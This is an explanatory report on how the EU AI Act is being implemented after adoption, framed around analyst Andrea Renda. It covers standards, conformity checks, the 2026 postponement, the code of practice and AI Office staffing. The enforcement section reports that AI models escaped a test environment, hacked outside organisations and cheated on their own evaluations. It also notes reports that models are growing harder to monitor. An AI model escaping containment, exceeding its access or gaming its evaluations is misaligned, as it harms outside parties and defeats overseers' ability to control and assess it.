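# Andrea Renda on implementing the EU AI Act after its adoption

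## Who is Andrea Renda, and what did the AI Act leave to be settled after its adoption?

Andrea Renda is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels, where he studies how governments design and evaluate regulation. He has worked on the EU's AI Act since before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its obligations were set to apply later, and many depended on technical documents and public authorities that did not yet exist. The EU and its member states have since been writing the documents and setting up the authorities, and Renda has commented on parts of that work in interviews and joint papers.

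### Renda's background

Renda took a first degree in economics in Rome, a master's in law and economics at Hamburg and a doctorate in the same field at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The field uses economic methods to work out what legal rules cost and how they change behaviour. He became Director of Research at CEPS on 1 November 2023, according to its *Andrea Renda* profile page, and also leads its unit on regulation, innovation and the digital economy. He teaches digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence and sits on the board of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

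Renda has worked with AI policymakers in several roles. He was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission set up in 2018 for outside advice before it drafted any AI law. He co-chairs an expert working group on AI risk at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. He also co-directs the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a joint project of CEPS and the Brookings Institution in Washington that holds closed discussions among officials, companies and researchers. He advised EU policymakers during the negotiations on the Act, according to the notes to Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief*, on which he appeared at the time.

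Renda made his most concrete contribution before the Commission proposed the Act. For each major law, the Commission prepares an impact assessment, which analyses the problem, the options and their likely costs. It commissioned an outside study to support the one for the AI Act, and Renda was project leader. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues delivered the final report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, in 2021. Six of its authors were from CEPS, four from the consultancy ICF and three from the consultancy Wavestone. According to CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* project page, the team reviewed the literature and compared AI policy across countries, analysed the replies to the Commission's public consultation, including more than 400 position papers, and estimated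 costs with the help of focus groups and expert interviews. The Commission wrote the impact assessment itself, so the choices in the proposal were its own. But Renda helped to build the evidence base for the law whose application he is now judging, which gives him unusual knowledge of it and some stake in its success.

CEPS receives funding from large technology companies that develop AI covered by the Act. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a report on technical standards from the Brookings and CEPS project, disclosed that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were donor members of CEPS. The disclosure gives no amounts and does not connect the donations to Renda's research.

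### The Act's rules and their original dates

Most duties in the Act fall on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have lighter duties. How much a provider must do depends on the system's purpose, and the Act sorts uses into four levels of risk.

The top tier covers uses that the EU bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight were in the law as adopted. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.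 This ninth ban applies from December 2026.

High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and a provider may sell them only if they meet set requirements. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. AI also falls under the high-risk rules if it is a product already subject to EU safety law, or a safety part of one. *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, gives medical devices, toys, lifts and radios as examples of such products.

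Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine. *The AI Act Explained* (Ulbrich, 2024) also mentions watermarks and labels for generated content. Martin Ulbrich, by then a senior expert at the Commission, had been the Commission's contact for the 2021 study that Renda led. All other systems count as minimal risk and face no new rules. Slides from the EU AI Office (2025) give spam filters and AI in video games as examples.

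This scheme works for a system with a known purpose, but it works badly for a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into many companies' products. The same model might draft a birthday message in one product and rank job applicants in another. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for these models during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and comply with EU copyright law, according to AI World's *AI Act* page. (Renda is principal investigator of AI World, a research project, though the page is unsigned.) Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The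 Act as adopted presumed systemic risk in any model whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

Supervision is divided the same way. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and coordinates the Act's application across the EU. For AI systems, each member state names a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks systems on the market and can order corrections or fines.

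The law as adopted set four main dates on which its obligations would begin:

- 2 February 2025 for the banned practices
- 2 August 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models
- 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in the listed uses, and for the transparency duties
- 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law

The bans and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule, but in 2026 the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Create Breathing Room for AI Governance* reports.

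### What adoption left open

In June 2024 the EU settled who has duties under the Act and, in general terms, what those duties are, but not how a company shows that it has met them. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications must ensure that its system reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act contains no figure or test for this. The firm's engineers therefore cannot tell what accuracy to aim for, and a regulator would have trouble enforcing the requirement.

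Much of this openness is deliberate. The Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's method for product safety, in which the law sets essential requirements, technical standards supply the detail, and a CE mark on the product signals compliance. Legislators do not have to write engineering specifications, and engineers can revise a standard without reopening the law. In slides on the European Court of Auditors' website, Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, counts 23 EU laws in this framework.

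In the recruitment firm's case, the Commission would ask CEN-CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21, to write a standard on accuracy. The text becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators presume the firm meets the requirements the standard covers. The firm may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Before it sells the software, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can do this check itself for recruitment software, but some other systems, including many medical devices, need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task.

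If the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, or deliver inadequate ones, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Kerry notes that the final Act allows this on narrower grounds than the Commission had proposed, and that lawmakers meant the power to be used sparingly. The system therefore depends heavily on the standards bodies, whose work on the AI Act fell behind schedule.

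Applying a product-safety method to AI is also difficult because ordinary product law protects health and safety, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Zenner's slides point to a lack of experience with rights under the New Legislative Framework, above all in technical standards. Engineers know how to specify the load that a lift cable must bear, but specifying when a hiring tool treats women fairly is partly a political question, and specialists disagree about whether standards bodies should answer it at all. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant at an April 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI argued that standards lose their authority once they become political instruments. The reply was that standards must still take account of human rights law.

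Standards are still unfinished, and the Commission also had to issue guidelines, which are non-binding documents that explain how it interprets the law. It has published those on the banned practices and on the definition of an AI system. *Robust governance for the AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of a 2024 academic paper, also lists guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, along with two kinds of binding secondary legislation. Delegated acts let the Commission change or supplement details of the law, but the European Parliament or the member states can block them. Implementing acts let it set uniform rules for applying the law, under the control of a committee of member states.

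For general-purpose AI models, the main instrument is the code of practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply. AI World describes the code as a bridge to harmonised standards, which might take up to three years for these models, while the providers' duties began after one. The code was due by May 2025 and appeared in July, a few weeks before those duties applied. Each member state also has to name its authorities, give them powers and set penalties in national law.

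Many of the Act's provisions also stayed vague because the final negotiations took place under time pressure from the June 2024 European elections, according to *The Finalized EU AI Act*, an analysis that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published on the day the Act entered into force. Guidelines, and eventually courts, will have to resolve these ambiguities. They differ from the gaps left to standards, where legislators chose to let engineers decide on test methods.

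Renda puts more weight on the technology. In an August 2025 interview published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas as *Europe's AI moment* (2025), he called the Act "a very difficult piece of legislation that still hasn't been fully implemented". According to the interviewer's account, AI changed so much during the six or seven years the law took to develop that lawmakers had to rewrite entire sections. That period must include the preparatory work before 2021. The Act had not been fully implemented partly because, under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were not due to apply for another year. Renda's judgement that the law is difficult is more informative, though he does not say in the published interview which provisions he had in mind.

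### Renda's texts and talks on the subject

Some of the material connected with Renda is not evidence of his views. Kerry is the sole author of the 2024 standards report and thanks Renda in it for his help. The Forum's 2026 articles list Renda among several authors, but they also summarise meetings held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what. A remark in those summaries could come from any participant.

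Renda's own texts and talks are these:

- Before adoption, during the negotiations: an interview on Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief*.
- 11 July 2024: Renda (2024), in *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, a CEPS paper on public support for AI research and innovation. It came out the day before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, but the Act's application is not its subject.
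- 26 August 2025: the Funcas interview, with its accompanying podcast episode in the series *Future is Blue*.

The joint texts, with all their authors, are these:

- 2021: the study for the Commission's impact assessment, by Renda, Jane Arroyo, Rosanna Fanni, Moritz Laurer, Agnes Sipiczki, Timothy Yeung, George Maridis, Meena Fernandes, Gabor Endrodi, Simona Milio, Vivien Devenyi, Stefan Georgiev and Ghislain de Pierrefeu.
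- November 2023: *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind*, by Pierre-Alexandre Balland and Renda, a CEPS paper that argues for a united European effort in AI.
- 10 February 2025: *Network architecture for global AI policy*, by Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, on international cooperation.
- 17 July 2026: *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, by Brooke Tanner, Derek Belle, Elham Tabassi, Kerry, Nicoleta Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff.
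- 11 August 2026: *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, which mentions the postponement of the high-risk rules.

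## How do the high-risk rules become standards and checks, and why were they postponed?

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, choose suitable training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and handling incidents. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard supplied technical detail for any of these duties.

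### From legal text to CE mark

The European Commission asked CEN-CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to the Commission, the request covers ten subjects. Most match a requirement in the Act, such as risk management or human oversight, and one is conformity assessment.

JTC 21 then drafts the texts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society groups join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts fit the law, but do not write them. Existing international standards help only in part. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, has different aims and definitions from the Act, so the Commission requested a new standard. National bodies and other interested parties comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, and the draft then normally goes to a formal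 vote.

A standard published by CEN-CENELEC gives a provider a legal advantage only after the Commission compares it with the Act, is satisfied, and cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, systems that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, and an annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which requirements. The regulator can still act against such a system but must prove that it falls short. Once the conformity assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it.

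### Two providers without a standard

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For nearly all the uses in the Act's list, including screening job applicants' CVs, the provider checks its own system whether or not standards exist. With a harmonised standard on accuracy, a company selling CV-screening software would run the prescribed tests and file the results. Without one, it must choose its own measure, such as how often the software ranks a qualified applicant too low, and justify the error rate it accepts. It must do the same for data quality, logging and oversight. A regulator may later reject its choices, and the company may have to redo the work when a standard appears.

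A second company sells a system that identifies people in camera footage by their faces. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones in the Act's list that can require a notified body. If this provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, it may choose between checking the system itself and going to a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it has no choice. A notified body must then examine its quality management system and technical documentation. (For systems meant for the police or for immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority does this job.)

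The missing standard is therefore a greater burden for the second company, which faces the same uncertainty as the first but must also pay for an outside audit and wait for the result. The one standard available does not help, because it covers the company's quality management, while the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that this option remains when the product contains high-risk AI, but the manufacturer then needs standards for the AI as well.

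### The 2021 cost estimates

No known text or talk gives Renda's own view of harmonised standards, conformity assessment or the postponement. His closest connection to the subject is the 2021 study for the Commission, whose cost estimates he produced jointly with his co-authors.

The study's best-known figure is 17%, the estimated extra cost of compliance as a share of investment in an AI system. Mueller gave a far larger total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, and estimated that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson describe as a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*.

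*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply published in CEPS's name, objected that the Center had applied the 17% to all AI investment. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would bear the cost, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15% to count as high-risk. On the 10% assumption, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. Even that is too high, because the 17% applies to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements, and most companies test their products for accuracy even when no law requires it.

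CEPS suspected that the €400,000 figure came from adding two numbers in the study. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system pays less, and a company that sells no high-risk AI does not need one.

CEPS was right about the total cost for the economy, but a start-up with one high-risk product and no quality management system would still face the full set-up cost. CEPS itself called such costs "relevant", especially for smaller firms. Lawmakers have since responded to this problem in the Omnibus, which extends a simplified form of quality management to all small and medium-sized companies. Previously, only the very smallest could use it.

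All these figures are for the Commission's 2021 proposal and rest on assumptions that CEPS acknowledged others could dispute. They do not estimate the cost of the final Act or the cost to a provider of complying without standards.

### Objections to the method

Critics object both to the use of product-safety law for protecting rights and to the influence of large companies over the standards.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU's earlier digital laws, including its data protection law, did not regulate through technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination and loss of privacy, but suggests that standards could at least specify which statistical properties of the data are worth measuring, and in which contexts.

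Carnegie's suggestion is reasonable but limited. A standard could make every provider of CV-screening software measure the gap between men and women in the same way, so a regulator could compare products. But courts would still have to decide how large a gap is allowed under discrimination law, which still applies to the employer.

Self-assessment is another concern. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* says that it reduces paperwork but may weaken oversight and the protection of rights, since outside checks are compulsory in very few cases. Authorities can inspect a system after it reaches the market, but this safeguard works only if they have the staff to do it.

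The complaint about corporate influence appeared early in CEPS's commentary *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023). National standards bodies consist mostly of companies, which have more money for standards work than civil society groups do. JTC 21 did not publish its members' names or clearly explain how it worked. Open Future's *Clément Perarnaud on the role of standards* (2023), published the same day as the commentary, attributed the same points to Perarnaud, so the commentary is not evidence of Renda's views.

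CEN-CENELEC denies that the process is closed to outsiders. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, it says that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants ever in European AI standardisation, including small firms and non-governmental organisations, and has a task group devoted to inclusiveness. The EU also pays some experts to take part. Its StandICT.eu programme, which covers digital standards in general, has given more than €7 million to over 900 people, an average of about €8,000 each. That would not pay for the years of meetings that a large company can send its staff to.

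The complaint about secrecy persists. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How the standards fell behind

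The 2023 CEPS commentary called the two years then planned for the standards "possibly unrealistic". CEN-CENELEC did miss the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission extended it to August 2025, and CEN-CENELEC missed that too, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN-CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft was well received in its public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of the standard. Although the enquiry stayed open to everyone, the measures saved time partly by reducing outside influence on the first version, which companies will build their systems around.

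Meanwhile, the Commission changed its mind about the timetable. In September 2025, one of its officials told members of the European Parliament that there would be no general pause (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). On 19 November, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The starting date would depend on whether standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). For the listed uses, the rules would start in December 2027 at the latest.

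Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. The final law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. It contains fixed dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as CV screening and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
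| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

CEN-CENELEC published the first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. The standard mainly covers Article 17 and leaves the accuracy, data and oversight of the system itself to other standards, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerates when it writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything". It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still in development.

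EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its public enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after December 2026 will come too late for the listed uses.

### The argument over the delay

The European Union says in the law's preamble that it postponed the rules mainly because the standards, other guidance and national authorities were late, and because keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive without good reason. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, had asked for 24 more months for similar reasons.

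Others in industry wanted more than a delay. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), from the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for a quick postponement followed by a separate review of the Act's structural problems, with machinery and medical technology firms in mind. Lawmakers met some of these demands by moving machinery out of most of the Act's direct rules and into machinery's own safety law. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) still argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

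In July 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged it not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli questions the usual explanation that the Act was postponed because standards weren't ready. She argues that the law could have applied without them, since standards are voluntary and providers can show compliance in other ways. But it could not work without national enforcement, and she considers the member states' delays the more substantial factor.

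Caroli's point is strong for CV screening, where the provider could have assessed its own system in August 2026, at some cost and legal risk. It is weaker for biometrics, where an outside audit is compulsory without standards, and the arrangements for authorising auditors were also late.

The sixteen-month delay also exempts more products from the high-risk requirements even after the new date. A system lawfully on the market before that date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A CV-screening tool launched for private employers in November 2027 would be exempt, and so would later copies of the same model. Software companies that update their tools often may soon lose the exemption.

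The final dates are fixed, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. The Commission could then issue common specifications instead. Without these, providers would have to comply with no standards to follow, which the postponement was meant to prevent, unless lawmakers amended the Act again.

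## Who enforces the Act, and do they have the staff and expertise?

National regulators have until December 2027 to prepare for most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission got no such extension for general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for them with fines, through its AI Office. Shortly before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The AI Office therefore had a serious case as soon as these powers took effect.

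### Who does what

The AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, ask for access to the model and test it. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

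National authorities supervise most AI systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) explains that each member state must name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which authorises and monitors notified bodies. If a recruitment firm builds CV-screening software on OpenAI's model, the firm answers to its national authority for the software, and OpenAI answers to the AI Office for the model.

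With the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed to move more supervision to Brussels. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described two kinds of AI system that the AI Office would take over:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider
- systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, as the EU's Digital Services Act defines them

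If OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. Lawmakers changed other parts of the proposal before adopting it, so the final wording may differ. The same-provider rule is better supported, because *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also describes the AI Office as the market surveillance authority for such systems.

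Three other bodies only give advice. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Scientific Panel has up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. The Board held its tenth meeting in November 2026, but the Forum held only its second and was still adopting its rules of procedure, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes.

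### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, and the code of practice turns them into measures that the AI Office can check. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It has three chapters, and ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out who each one is for:

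- Transparency, for all providers. It includes a standard form for documenting a model.
- Copyright, for all providers.
- Safety and security, only for providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter regulates how a company organises itself as well as how it tests its models. For example, a provider must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who independently checks the work. It must also give those people enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

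The code came out on 10 July 2025, two months late and after three drafts, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The large consultation and the disputes during drafting probably explain much of the delay. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code about three weeks later.

The Commission promises providers that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not a presumption of conformity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Signing therefore gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must explain its own way of meeting them.

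OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's AI code of practice, and Google committed to signing it. Meta had not signed when Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) appeared in August. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year, and its enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 starts in August 2027.

### Objections to the code

In July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were complex and hurt Europe's competitiveness. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of "over-reach" that would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. According to its text, however, the code creates no new obligations and only helps providers meet those in the Act. Meta can also comply in another way. Chatham House says many companies signed despite their protests.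 This weakens the claim that the code is unworkable, though some may have signed mainly to avoid closer scrutiny.

Civil society groups had nearly opposite complaints. Some accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving large American companies privileged access, and others said the speed and technical difficulty of the drafting kept people out. Some also objected that the drafts weakened protections for fundamental rights. Chatham House calls the process transparent and inclusive, and suggests a public report on its shortcomings so that later versions can improve. Partnership on AI, which took part in the process, is also supportive in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. But an open process still favours companies that can assign lawyers and engineers to every draft.

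In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. They said the EU needs to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results. To do so, the AI Office needs engineers who can repeat the safety tests that companies report their models have passed.

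### Staff at the AI Office

The published figures show steady growth:

- May 2024: the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).
- December 2024: about 85 people were in post, and only some 30 of them worked on implementing the Act, by the count of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024).
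- November 2025: the office planned to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).
- 2026: more than 140 people were in post, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
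- 31 July 2026: the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News.

The Commission has therefore reached its 2024 target, but that target was for the whole office, including units that work on robotics, health and innovation policy. The AI safety unit, which has most of the expertise for examining advanced models, is much smaller. Stan put the evaluation team at 36 people in July 2026. Voss had wanted more than 200 people in the regulation and safety units alone by the end of 2025.

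Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no AI law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AI Office has trouble matching that staffing because the work requires rare skills, and candidates must hold European citizenship and be willing to move to Brussels. Most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the shortage is more of people than of suitable skills.

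In September 2026 eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. AI Founders expects the current team to mostly respond to complaints rather than carry out systematic checks. That is plausible, although the AI Office can still send the same written questions to many providers at once, as it did in August.

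### National authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. That May, an AI Office official estimated that 95% of them had chosen a structure, according to Kroet's *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight*. But Pinto found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted a national law to implement the Act. The other 14 had public plans, but the governments of Bulgaria and Germany had not endorsed theirs.

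No comparable count of named authorities is known for late 2026. The nearest measure is the number of countries with a national AI law. In April 2026, only Denmark, Finland and Italy had one, and another nine countries had proposals, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). A government can announce that its telecoms regulator will supervise AI, but companies face little risk of enforcement by that regulator until parliament passes such a law.

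Regulators are also short of money. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, in May 2025, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025). He added that technology companies pay far more than regulators, and that governments that invest in AI firms may not want to enforce rules against them. Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build capacity. On that estimate, some would still be unprepared when the rules for listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027.

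Regulators have described the same difficulty. In April 2024 Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, said it was "not ready" and lacked money, skills and people. Two years later Dale Sunderland of Ireland's Data Protection Commission was still asking for staff and technical expertise, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. The Irish regulator already deals with large language models under data protection law, so it starts with more experience than most.

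### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

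The summer's security incidents became the subject of a separate inquiry. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk recounts that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

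By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The legal basis for a fine is uncertain. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have no power to punish the conduct, even with more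 staff.

Voss remains dissatisfied with enforcement, which he said in the autumn was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission got close to a formal investigation within four months of gaining its new powers, which is fairly quick for a new regulator. But so far it is only known to have sent written questions, which depend on the companies' own accounts of what happened.

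### Renda's views on regulators

Renda's clearest position on the AI Office predates the Act's adoption. In *What's in a name?*, he and Engler argued for a broad legal definition of AI, combined with a dedicated AI Office with a high degree of autonomy to adapt the Act to individual sectors and uses. Renda has no known remarks from 2024 on the AI Office or national authorities, and no known statements assessing the code of practice or staffing levels.

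The EU created the AI Office inside the Commission, made general-purpose AI models its main task, and left most uses in particular sectors to national authorities. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) preferred that the Commission share the work with one or more separate EU agencies. The Omnibus proposal is somewhat closer to what Renda and Engler wanted, since it would put the AI Office in charge of some finished systems as well as models.

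In the August 2025 Funcas interview, Renda said, in the interviewer's paraphrase, that regulators will need to work closely with experts in each sector. Most of the countries in Cullen International's survey that had proposed or named market surveillance authorities planned to divide enforcement among several authorities. This could help because a banking regulator, for example, already understands how lenders use statistical models. But if every authority needs its own AI specialists, the shortage that Zenner described gets worse.

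To address this, Novelli and colleagues suggest that an existing regulator host a "competence centre", where lawyers and computer scientists would form teams for specific cases. This would put Renda's advice into practice with fewer specialists, although the centre would still have to recruit them.

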